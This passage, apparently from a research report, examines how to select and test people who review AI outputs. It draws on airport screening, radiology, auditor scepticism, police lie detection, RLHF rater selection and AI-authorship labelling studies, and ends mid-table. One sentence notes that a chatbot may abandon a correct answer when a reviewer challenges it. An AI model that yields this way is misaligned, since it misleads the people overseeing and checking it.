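The researchers also compared 101 screeners hired with the help of the test with 453 hired without it. After about a year in the job, the first group did much better on a separate test with many kinds of prohibited items. The method of hiring accounted for about 28% of the variation in these scores. But the first group was also much younger, with an average age of 35 compared with 49 in the second. After adjustment for age and experience, the method of hiring accounted for 7% of the variation. Even this adjustment is not very reliable, because the new screeners had about one year of experience and everyone in the other group had at least two, so the researchers could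 not compare people with equal experience.

CASRA (2019), which sells the test, claims that people with the right visual abilities generally perform 20% better in certification tests than screeners hired without an assessment. The correlation with work performance is better evidence than this vendor's figure.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Screeners rarely see a real weapon, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this in simulated baggage screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people about four times as likely to miss a target. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the same problem in trained staff.

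The effect can be very strong for rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

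| Where the radiologists read the mammograms | Cancers missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

Each of the 15 cancers that the hospital readers had missed was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six, so the cancers could be seen. The last two columns, calculated from the group rates, suggest that radiologists needed more evidence to flag a mammogram in normal work than in the laboratory. The drop in d′ could easily be due to chance. The settings also differed in that everyone in the laboratory knew it was a study, though Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, try harder when the patients seem real.

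For AI review, this means that reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves and makes fewer of them. It also means that a test full of errors is likely to understate a reviewer's miss rate in real work.

### Testing AI reviewers with planted errors

An employer could test people who check AI outputs in the same way. It would collect outputs from the system, have experts establish which are right, and mix known errors with correct outputs. Candidates would check them under normal working conditions, and the employer would count hits and false alarms.

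The main question is how many errors to plant. If a reviewer's true miss rate is m and the test contains n planted errors, the 95% margin around the measured rate is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(m × (1 − m) / n).

For a reviewer who misses 20% of errors, a test with 50 planted errors has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 11 percentage points, so the measured miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 31%. The table also shows how long the test would take if each output needs three minutes and half the outputs are correct.

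| Planted errors | 95% margin | Correct outputs | Time per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.7 points | 25 | 2.5 hours |
| 50 | 11.1 points | 50 | 5 hours |
| 100 | 7.8 points | 100 | 10 hours |
| 200 | 5.5 points | 200 | 20 hours |
| 400 | 3.9 points | 400 | 40 hours |

Halving the margin takes four times as many errors. Comparing two people is even harder. An employer would need to give each reviewer about 290 errors to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one who misses 20% of them from one who misses 30%.

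The correct outputs double the length of the test, but the employer needs them to measure false alarms. Fifty correct outputs measure a false-alarm rate of 10% to within about 8 points, and 200 to within about 4. (An auditor needs the same two rates to correct a reported error rate.)

A short test can help in choosing among many candidates even if it measures each one imprecisely. In the same hypothetical pool, chance adds about 7 points of noise to each score on a test with 50 planted errors. The scores would then correlate at about 0.83 with candidates' true hit rates, and the top quarter of scorers would catch about 70 errors out of 100, compared with the pool's average of 60. With only ten planted errors, the correlation would be about 0.55 and the top quarter would catch about 67, still more than the 63.8 caught by the top quarter on a questionnaire with a correlation of 0.3.

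These are best-case figures because they assume that the job has the same kinds of error as the test and that people check equally carefully in both. They are also based on ranking people only by how many errors they catch. The top scorers will do slightly worse in the long run than they did on the test. A candidate who catches 80% of the errors in the 50-error test will probably catch about 74% in the long run.

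Most of the money would go on candidates' time and on the experts who establish the right answers. The employer can reuse the outputs for many candidates, but has to replace them when people start sharing the answers or when a new version of the AI makes different mistakes.

Planting errors in daily work avoids the separate test but takes longer. A reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day, 1% of them planted, would need 25 working days to see 50 planted errors and 100 days to see 200. In Evans and colleagues' hospital, each radiologist saw only about eight of the 100 added cases, far too few for individual scores. Somebody must also stop the planted errors from being used. Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from any official interpretation. They suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine quality checks.

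#### Can reviewers recognise the planted errors?

A test that uses artificial-looking planted errors measures how well people spot planted errors rather than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images with projected threats from their own airport. By the screeners' ratings, 34% of the images had a badly placed object or an implausible scene. Some objects appeared to pass through other things in the bag, and some scenes showed a gun on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would not hide it.

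Airports use the results to manage staff. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum. The average hit rate at this airport was 88%, and some of those hits may have been easy. The hit rate also leaves out false alarms.

Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, since the screeners found two thirds of the images realistic. Faults were also much more common in the images for loose items in a tray (65%) than in those for bags (8%). Placing the images better would remove many of the obviously fake ones.

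Real errors are more convincing than invented ones. Evans and colleagues used real mammograms, including some from women whose cancer an earlier reader had missed, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. An employer could likewise use real AI mistakes that someone found later. The test would still leave out mistakes that nobody has found, which may be the hardest to catch.

#### Does a test with many errors predict work with few?

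A test with a realistic error rate often takes too long. If 1% of a system's outputs are wrong, a candidate would have to check 5,000 outputs to come across 50 errors, which would take 250 hours at three minutes each. Employers will therefore want tests in which errors are common, even though people behave differently when errors are rare.

Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, found that a test with common targets can show who is better at finding rare ones. They had 141 students search for a letter T among 24 shapes, most of them similar-looking Ls. The students found 58% of the Ts when half of the displays contained one, and 40% when only a tenth did. But students who did well in one version also tended to do well in the other (r = 0.67), and those who did well with common targets raised fewer false alarms when targets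 were rare, even though the version with common targets had only 54 scored displays.

So the test probably gives the wrong miss rate but roughly the right ranking. An employer could use it to choose people, then measure their actual miss rate by planting a few errors in their daily work. But the evidence comes from students looking for letters, and a rate of one in ten is still high compared with the 0.3% of mammograms that show cancer in normal screening.

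Students who searched longer before deciding that there was no T did better with rare targets (r = 0.79, the strongest correlation in the study). People who rushed also missed more errors in Beck and colleagues' emissions study. Adding five personality traits, measured by questionnaire, raised the share of variation explained only from about 50% to 52%.

#### Does the skill carry over?

Someone who is good at finding wrong dates may be poor at finding wrong diagnoses. Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues (2019), in *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, caution that results from students doing simple searches may not apply to professionals inspecting complex images.

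The airport data suggest that a test works better the closer it is to the job. Scores on the test with only guns and knives correlated at 0.41 with detection at work. Scores on the later test, which showed explosives, chemicals and many other prohibited items in colour, correlated at 0.54. The second test measures knowledge that screeners acquire through training, so it suits people already in the job better than applicants. An employer choosing reviewers for medical summaries should still test them on medical summaries, preferably from the AI system they will check.

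Planted errors in daily work can also change what people look for. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, took 250 ordinary displays, a tenth of which had a target, and added 50 with a known target and feedback. People then found more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Eye tracking showed that people directed their attention towards items that resembled the frequently planted target, rather than searching more of the display.

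If an employer plants mostly wrong dates, reviewers may get better at finding wrong dates but no better at finding other errors, even as their scores on the planted errors rise. Employers can reduce this risk by planting many kinds of error, including rare ones, and changing them often. Reviewers may still do better on the planted errors than on the AI's own mistakes, so it is worth having an expert occasionally check outputs the reviewers have accepted.

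## Auditors and police investigators chosen or trained to be suspicious

Accounting firms and police forces wanted suspicious checkers long before anyone reviewed AI outputs. Financial auditors check accounts prepared by a company's managers, and professional standards require them to keep "a questioning mind". Police investigators decide whether suspects are lying, and many take courses on how to tell. Researchers have studied whether suspicion makes either group better at the job.

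### The Hurtt scale

The best-known questionnaire in auditing is the Hurtt Professional Skepticism Scale, which the accounting researcher Kathy Hurtt published in 2010. People rate 30 statements from 1 to 6, so totals run from 30 to 180. Quadackers (2009), in *A study of auditors' skeptical characteristics and their relationship to skeptical judgments*, describes the six traits that it measures:

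- a questioning mind, which demands reasons and proof
- suspension of judgement, or being slow to decide
- search for knowledge, or curiosity
- interpersonal understanding, an interest in the motives and integrity of the people who supply evidence
- self-confidence, the courage to act on the evidence
- self-determination, or deciding for oneself when the evidence is sufficient

One item is "It is easy for other people to convince me" (reverse-scored), and another is about waiting to decide until one has looked at all the available information. Only one of the six traits concerns other people's motives, so someone who thinks well of most people can still score high.

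The 181 Dutch auditors who completed the scale for Quadackers averaged 132, and the lowest score was 103, just under the midpoint of 105. Nearly every auditor claims to be fairly sceptical, which makes it hard to tell them apart by their scores.

### Neutral scepticism and presumptive doubt

Auditors disagree about how suspicious they should be. Under neutral scepticism, an auditor makes no assumption about whether managers are honest and judges by the evidence. Under presumptive doubt, the auditor assumes some dishonesty until the evidence shows otherwise, as forensic accountants do. An American auditing standard states the neutral position explicitly, as the international standard on fraud did until 2005.

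Supporters of presumptive doubt point to frauds that auditors overlooked. In a 2001 analysis of fraud cases brought by the US securities regulator, Beasley and colleagues found too little scepticism in 60% of the audits and too little evidence in 80%. But all of these audits missed a fraud. No regulator brings a case against an auditor for checking an honest company too thoroughly, so looking only at such cases will always make more suspicion seem better.

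Presumptive doubt amounts to a lower threshold for flagging (a lower c). So does scepticism as the accounting researcher Mark Nelson defined it in 2009, because a more sceptical auditor in his sense needs more persuasive evidence before accepting a claim as correct. An auditor can fit either description without being any better at telling true claims from false ones (a higher d′). Presumptive doubt could still suit clients where fraud is likely or where missing it would do serious harm.

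*An empirical evaluation of future auditors in the U.S.A. and India* (2022) found three dimensions in the Hurtt scale, including presumptive doubt, although researchers usually treat the scale as a measure of neutral scepticism. Nolder and Kadous (2018) point out in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory* that researchers also disagree about whether scepticism is a trait.

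### Which scale predicts sceptical judgements?

Quadackers gave 376 auditors from the four largest accounting firms in the Netherlands a case about a client whose gross margin had risen unexpectedly. The finance director said this was because the company was selling a different mix of products. About half of the auditors read that the client had cautious managers and strict controls. The others read that it had aggressive managers with profit-based bonuses, who sometimes let the controls slip.

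The auditors estimated how likely the director's explanation was to be right and how likely fraud was, and listed other possible explanations. They also budgeted hours for the audit, knowing that the previous year's had taken 100. Each then completed two of four personality scales. The four included the Hurtt scale and Rotter's 1967 Interpersonal Trust Scale, which has 25 items, such as whether most salesmen describe their products honestly. With its scoring reversed, Rotter's scale measures presumptive doubt.

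The regression coefficients give the approximate effect of being one standard deviation more sceptical on each scale:

| Judgement | Distrust (reversed Rotter), strong controls | Distrust, weak controls | Hurtt, strong controls | Hurtt, weak controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the director is right | −3.1 points | −2.8 points | −0.3 points | −4.3 points |
| Chance of fraud | +2.7 points | +8.5 points | +2.2 points | +2.0 points |
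| Possible errors listed | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Hours budgeted | +3.2 | +5.7 | +4.0 | +11.4 |

Many of these effects could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that distrustful auditors believed the director less and considered fraud more likely, especially where controls were weak, and that high scorers on the Hurtt scale listed more possible errors. The effect of Hurtt scores on hours is borderline. More auditors took the Rotter scale than the Hurtt scale (291 against 181), so effects of Rotter scores could reach significance more easily.

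The client's circumstances mattered much more than the auditor's personality. Reading about weak controls raised the estimated chance of fraud by about 23 points for an auditor with an average trust score. The rise was about 29 points for an auditor one standard deviation less trusting than average, and about 17 points for an auditor one standard deviation more trusting. If weak controls are a sign of fraud, the distrustful auditors responded more strongly to relevant evidence, which is better than being suspicious of every client. But Quadackers notes that the case had no correct answer, so we can't tell whose estimates were better.

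Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, compared the two scales in 96 auditors from one firm, apparently the same ones who had completed both for the dissertation. The reversed trust scale predicted sceptical judgements better than the Hurtt scale, particularly in higher-risk settings. Since auditing standards call for more scepticism where risk is higher, the researchers conclude that the results support presumptive doubt.

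That conclusion goes too far, because the comparison shows only that distrust predicts distrustful judgements, not that those judgements are correct. An auditor who thinks most people are dishonest will naturally say that this director may be dishonest, much as people who found monitoring unnecessary told Merritt and colleagues that they would monitor less.

The prediction may not be reliable either. A statistical review of experiments, *The link between trait and state professional skepticism* (2021), found no noticeable average relationship between auditors' general scepticism and how sceptical they were in a particular situation. Correlations were weaker in studies that used the reversed Rotter scale than in those that used other scales, the opposite of what Quadackers and his co-authors found. Both they and the review found a weaker link when the risk was low.

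Among the Dutch auditors, partners trusted people more than their juniors did but made the most sceptical judgements. Quadackers suggests that training and experience compensate for a trusting nature. Selection could explain part of the difference in trust. *Checking, not trusting*, a study of trust in the auditing profession, found that less trusting, more effective auditors tend to leave, while highly trusting, less effective ones stay. Either way, a firm that chose its reviewers by distrust would pass over many of the partners, despite their sceptical judgements.

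### Do sceptical auditors find more errors?

The best evidence for the Hurtt scale comes from an experiment that Hurtt and colleagues reported in 2008. Auditors with higher scores found more contradictions in the working papers they reviewed. IFAC's *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III* describes a similar 2015 finding for working papers on debt and inventory. But according to Quadackers, the high scorers in the 2008 experiment found fewer mechanical errors.

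An employer would want to know which kind of error matters more in the job, because a reviewer with a high score might notice that an AI summary contradicts itself but overlook a wrong digit in a table. The mixed result also suggests that high scorers weren't just quicker to flag errors, since that alone should have led them to catch more of both kinds. This research doesn't seem to link scores on the scale to misstatements that auditors found in a real client's books.

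#### Telling auditors their scores

Some international firms have used the Hurtt scale in training, telling staff their scores and encouraging those with low scores to be more sceptical. In *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested the two parts of this practice separately. Participants completed the scale and a week later examined two simulated cases in which a customer's reply didn't match the company's record of what the customer owed.

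Learning their score made people take more sceptical actions but did not make their judgements more accurate. Encouragement to be more sceptical improved accuracy without increasing the number of actions. In signal detection terms, learning the score seems to have lowered people's threshold, while encouragement seems to have improved their discrimination. However, two cases per person are too few to measure either properly. People's scores on the scale did not predict what they did.

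Encouraging auditors had better results than trying to teach students to doubt ChatGPT, possibly because an auditor who finds a mismatched record has something specific to investigate.

*Using Field-Based Evidence to Understand the Antecedents to Audit* is more favourable to trait scepticism. In a survey of more than 600 auditors at six firms, the trait was among the most important predictors of sceptical actions, along with feeling accountable and the firm's professional orientation. But the auditors reported their own actions, so the link may be another case of people answering two similar questions consistently.

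#### Warnings that a company may fail

Researchers can check one outcome in real audits, which is whether the company survives. An auditor who doubts that it will must include a going-concern warning in the audit report. Researchers count a false alarm if the company survives after a warning, and a miss if it fails without one. These counts are imperfect because a company can survive by luck, or fail partly because the warning frightened its lenders.

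The American Accounting Association's *Audit Partner Trait Skepticism and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions* summarises a study of 136 Belgian audit partners and 19,200 yearly reports on companies in financial distress. About 26% of the reports contained a going-concern warning. Clients of highly sceptical partners were about 2.6 percentage points more likely to receive one. *Does Professional Skepticism Affect Audit Quality?*, which looks like an earlier version of the study, measured scepticism with both the Hurtt and the Rotter scale.

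The number of extra warnings doesn't show whether they were right, though the summary treats them as a sign of better audits. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 distressed companies will fail, and that less sceptical partners issue warnings for 60 of these and 190 of the others. If sceptical partners have the same d′ and issue 26 more warnings only because their threshold is lower, about 3 of these will be for companies that fail and 23 for companies that survive. If sceptical partners are better at recognising failing companies, many more of the 26 could be correct.

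Studies of trust that count both false alarms and misses disagree. Ahn and Akamah (2022), in *Is There a Dark Side to Societal Trust in Auditors' Going Concern*, found fewer warnings and fewer false alarms where societal trust was high, but more misses, as a higher threshold for warning would produce. Khurana et al. found that audit partners from trusting cultures raised fewer false alarms without significantly more misses. This suggests they were better at telling failing clients from sound ones, unless the study was too small to detect the extra misses. Trust still had a drawback, because these partners' clients made more use of the flexibility in accounting rules to make profits look better. Both studies infer trust from a society or culture, so they are weak evidence about individuals.

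An auditor's own record may be more useful. *Does the Identity of Engagement Partners Matter to the Market?* found that partners who had raised many false alarms tended to raise more later, and the same was true of misses. A firm could look at both rates before assigning a partner.

#### What the extra suspicion costs

The Dutch experiment suggests that a firm appointing the quarter of auditors with the highest Hurtt scores would budget about 5 more hours per audit where controls are strong and perhaps 15 more where they are weak, compared with an average budget of 130 hours. Both figures are imprecise, and some of the extra hours might uncover a real problem.

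Behn and colleagues found in 1997 that clients were also less satisfied with more sceptical auditors. An auditor who investigates an odd figure and finds a good explanation has used up the client's time and patience without uncovering a problem. This may lead auditors to be less sceptical than they should be, so a firm that wants them to follow up doubts should give them credit for reasonable checks that find nothing.

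### Investigators who hear more lies

In 1999, Saul Kassin and Christina Fong had some students commit a mock crime, such as shoplifting, and others do something innocent. All of them then denied the crime in videotaped interrogations. Forty other students watched the tapes and judged who was lying. Half of them had first learned the supposed signs of lying from the Reid technique, a widely used American method of interrogation. The trained students were right 46% of the time, compared with 56% for the untrained ones, but were more confident.

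In *"He's guilty!"* (2002), Christian Meissner and Kassin applied signal detection theory to earlier studies and found that investigators and trained participants were more inclined than untrained people to judge a speaker deceptive. They then showed the 1999 tapes to 44 investigators from the United States and Canada, who were right about half the time, no better than chance. Experience and training made people more likely to answer "lie" without making them more accurate. The paper calls this tendency investigator bias.

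The investigators had a low threshold for suspicion and a d′ of around 0, so they suspected liars and truthful people about equally.

The experiment did not measure how suspicious the investigators were in general. In 2005, Jaume Masip and colleagues used a scale to measure generalised communicative suspicion, the belief that what people say is often untrue. Police officers scored higher than other people, perhaps because the job makes people suspicious or because suspicious people choose it.

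A police force would probably gain little by selecting people for their ability to spot lies, because people differ little in it. In a 2008 analysis of 247 samples, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that the standard deviation in this ability was less than one percentage point after they removed variation due to chance. People differed more in how readily they believed others. Choosing people for their suspicion would therefore change how readily they judged a statement to be a lie, but hardly change how well they told lies from truths.

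#### Evidence against investigator bias

Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull got a much better result in 2004 with 99 British police officers, who watched real suspects in police interviews. Other evidence had established which statements were true. The officers recognised 66% of the lies and 64% of the truths (d′ = 0.77, c close to 0), so they were clearly better than chance and not biased towards "lie". Real suspects have more to lose than students in a mock crime, which may make their lies easier to spot. The study had no comparison group of civilians, though, so it can't show whether police experience helped.

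Training can also do more than make people readier to suspect a lie. Valerie Hauch and colleagues combined 30 training studies in 2016 and found that training improved overall accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. People became better at recognising lies, while their ability to recognise truths hardly changed. Lessons about what people say worked better than lessons about body language.

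In 2010, Nancy Carter and Mark Weber showed people videos of job interviews in which some applicants lied, and found that those who trusted others more were better at detecting the lies. Most people they asked had expected a distrustful interviewer to be better at it. This is a single experiment and needs replication, but its result is the opposite of what an employer who selects for suspicion would hope for.

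### How far the comparison applies to AI

People trying to detect lies have very little evidence to work with. In a 2006 review of studies with more than 24,000 participants, Bond and DePaulo found that people recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, d′ was about 2 on the ordinary tables. People who check AI outputs against a source can differ much more in skill, so the finding that people hardly differ in their ability to detect lies may not apply to them.

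Suspicion can also change how a suspect behaves. When Kassin and colleagues led student interrogators to expect guilt in a 2003 experiment, the interrogators pressed harder, and observers thought the suspects seemed more defensive. Liars can change their story when they notice doubt, and dishonest managers can prepare documents for the auditor. A finished AI output stays the same however suspiciously someone reads it. A chatbot is a partial exception, since it may abandon a correct answer when a reviewer challenges it.

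In audits, the truth often never comes out. If an auditor accepts a false figure and nobody discovers it later, the miss doesn't appear in any statistics. An auditor who finds nothing wrong after extra testing can't be sure whether the client was honest or hid the problem well. Audit records are therefore a poor basis for estimating d′, except where they can be checked against outcomes such as company failures.

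A reviewer of AI outputs can often check a figure in a minute by opening the document it supposedly came from. Suspicion helps there only if it leads the reviewer to open the document, and a trusting reviewer who opens it every time will do just as well. A reviewer judging an AI forecast, or a summary of files that are no longer available, is in a position more like the investigator's. With so little to check, the reviewer's general view of AI could have more influence on what they flag.

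## How the choice of raters changes human evaluations of AI

Many evaluations of AI have no source document or answer key to check against. Raters judge which of two chatbot replies is better, whether a comment is toxic, or whether a decision was fair. Without agreed answers, nobody can count hits and false alarms, and a rater's attitude can change the result without producing a visible mistake.

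Developers also use some of these ratings to train the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's choices between a language model's responses and trains a second model to predict those choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly, so the raters' preferences affect how the language model responds.

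### Hiring raters who agree with the researchers

OpenAI described its choice of raters in some detail for InstructGPT, a language model from 2022. According to Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, candidates came from the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. The researchers judged them on four things:

- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because of toxic, sexual or political content
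- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of several responses
- how well they answered sensitive prompts themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech about

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively. They included the last question because the law did not allow them to hire by demographic group. They hired about 40 contractors.

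Selecting raters by how often they agree with researchers is sensible when the researchers are right, but when a judgement depends on values, it also removes careful raters whose values differ. Suppose that 30 of 100 comparisons depend on values and 70 on plain quality. A careful rater who shares the researchers' values agrees with them 80 times. A careful rater with opposite values agrees on 80% of the quality comparisons but only 20% of the others, or 62 times in total. A rater who shares the researchers' values but guesses on a third of the comparisons agrees about 70 times, and so ranks above the careful rater with opposite values.

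Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that contractors' beliefs and backgrounds may have affected the labels, and that the group did not represent the people who would use the model. Only 19 contractors answered a survey about themselves. Three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could use it to link a label to a rater's background. Most comparisons also had only one rater, which hid any disagreement.

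It is unclear how much strict selection improves the data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) found that raters comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, and that leaving out those who agreed less often did not help. Taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, the majority would have reached about 81%. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same summaries, either because these were hard to compare or because the raters shared a taste that the researchers didn't.

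#### What developers disclose now

Some developers still screen raters by agreement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, lists agreement between raters and agreement with experts as standard criteria. The developers of *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, gave candidates trial tasks and feedback, then kept only those whose agreement with expert labels reached a set threshold.

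*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a dataset of people's preferences between AI responses, describes checks that focus more on effort. In the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, and raters had to explain their choices in writing. During the main collection, they explained 28% of their choices. The researchers removed people who repeatedly wrote poor explanations, pasted text or seemed to use AI to write their explanations. A rater with unusual values could pass these checks by explaining their choices well, though someone still has to judge the explanations.

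*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed public documents on six series of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The documents mostly explained what raters had to do. They contained little about how the companies selected and trained raters, or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data.

Academic papers also often omit details about their raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on natural language processing (NLP). The papers reported how they recruited people for 90.4% of the tasks, but reported training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%. Papers that used people to evaluate a model gave less detail than those that used them to build a dataset. A language model extracted these figures from the papers. Its answers matched those agreed by the researchers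 about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two human readers matched each other.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective topics report raters' characteristics, such as age, gender and political orientation. Their examples don't include attitude to AI, although it may matter when raters know they are judging an AI.

### Beliefs that change what counts as toxic

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues (2021) asked politically diverse participants to rate the toxicity of online posts, and measured their beliefs about subjects such as free speech and race. More conservative participants and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

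So these participants differed from the others in which posts they considered toxic, not simply in how lenient or strict they were. Two panels could flag the same share of posts but disagree about which ones, and adjusting everyone's threshold would not make them agree. Sap and colleagues also found that a popular toxicity detector's scores reflected some people's beliefs and not others', so a company that used the detector would apply those beliefs to every post.

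Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite two later studies that support the general point that ratings depend on who the raters are. Pei and Jurgens (2023) found that demographic characteristics influenced ratings of offensiveness, and Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that social and political attitudes affected what people labelled as sexist or misogynistic.

An evaluator can't choose whose labels to use from these findings alone, because the choice depends on the question. The ratings of the people a post targets seem more relevant than the average of everyone's for judging whether it would offend its readers. Training raters in a written rule may reduce the influence of their beliefs when they judge whether a post breaks it.

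### Professionals who oversaw fair and discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether beliefs also affect people who oversee AI advice at work. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. Each chose between two applicants 12 times.

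The applicants were 528 people who had beforehand added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. The human resources professionals earned more if a person they hired had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if a borrower had repaid more.

A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used the applicants' gender and nationality and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

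Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Even when either AI strongly favoured an applicant, participants picked that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They would have earned more by always following the advice, but this probably overstates how good the AI was, because the researchers had trained it on data from the same applicants.

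The weak influence still affected who got chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared. With the generic AI, participants were instead biased against women, and also against Italians.

#### What the overseers already preferred

Before choosing applicants, participants said which kinds they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. The more strongly they preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose them. The AI's advice shifted choices somewhat, but the link between preferences and choices was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

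The evidence is firmer for nationality than for gender. The Joint Research Centre's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), separately analyses the participants who made their choices without AI. Their stated preferences predicted their choices for most characteristics, but not for gender or education.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This could happen even if they didn't listen to it selectively, because someone who prefers men will choose more men with or without advice, and so will agree more often with an AI that recommends men.

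Participants' opinions of the AI were much less informative. Those who said afterwards that they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed its recommendations, and participants rated the discriminatory AI as no less fair than the other one. As with the bail judges, asking people how they decide may be more informative than asking them about AI, though few people applying to check AI outputs would admit to preferring men or Germans.

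### The same story with a different author

People's opinion of AI can matter more when they compare its work with a human's. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 300 people in the United States each read one of two very short stories, both written by an AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers randomly told some readers that the author was an American writer called J. Taylor, told others that it was Claude, and gave the rest no author. They registered their analysis in advance and excluded 46 people who had forgotten who the author was said to be or had misunderstood the story.

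On average, the label did not reliably change how creative, enjoyable or original readers found the story, or how likely they were to recommend it. The combined rating out of 7 was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with neither. With 254 people, the study could have missed a small effect.

The averages concealed a difference between readers. Among those who thought Claude had written the story, a reader whose view of AI was one standard deviation more positive gave a recommendation rating 1.17 points higher. With the human label, the difference was only 0.39 points. These figures, together with the average ratings, give a rough idea of how the AI label would affect different panels:

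| Panel chosen from the readers | Effect of the AI label on recommendation, compared with the human label |
|---|---|
| The quarter least favourable to AI | −1.3 points |
| All readers | −0.3 points |
| The quarter most favourable to AI | +0.7 points |

(The table assumes that attitudes follow a bell curve and that their effect is linear. Todasco and Cesare report that the difference between the labels disappeared among favourable readers, so the +0.7 may well be chance.)

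A sceptical panel could therefore show a preference for human stories that a favourable panel, reading the same text, does not. The result needs replication because the link with attitudes was not one of the study's three hypotheses, and the study measured each reader's attitude with a single question. It is also unclear whether readers answered that question before or after reading the story.

Other experiments have had mixed results on how much a label matters. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of UK adults thought a text less accurate if it carried an AI label, but the label had little effect on their other judgements. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI-written relationship advice above advice from people, whichever label it had. However, 31% of them failed a check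 on whether they remembered the task, so many may not have taken in the label.

Hiding the source is an obvious way to reduce bias when an evaluation compares AI with people, and it may work fairly well for short texts. Todasco and Cesare's readers guessed that an unlabelled story had taken about 75 minutes to write, compared with 148 minutes for one credited to J. Taylor and 6 for one credited to Claude, so many of them apparently didn't suspect an AI.

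When both outputs come from an AI, as in most RLHF comparisons, there is less need to hide the source from raters. A rater who takes a point off everything an AI writes takes it off both responses, so the preference between them stays the same. A sceptic could still prefer a different style of answer, such as one that admits more uncertainty. When raters score a single output, the deduction doesn't cancel out, and a panel that dislikes AI can give a chatbot 3 out of 5 for helpfulness where another panel would give it 4.

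### Who else changes when the panel becomes more sceptical

People's attitudes to AI vary with their age, sex and work, so an employer who screens raters for scepticism also changes the panel's mix of ages, sexes and jobs. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 52% of US adults in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In June 2026, 9% were more excited than concerned.

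Pew Research Center also gives the figures by age. Suppose an evaluator recruits from the general public and accepts only people who are more concerned than excited about AI. The table shows how far each age group's share of the panel would differ from its share of the population.

| Age | More concerned, 2024 | Share of panel, 2024 | More concerned, 2026 | Share of panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
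| 18–29 | 39% | 24% too low | 55% | 6% too high |
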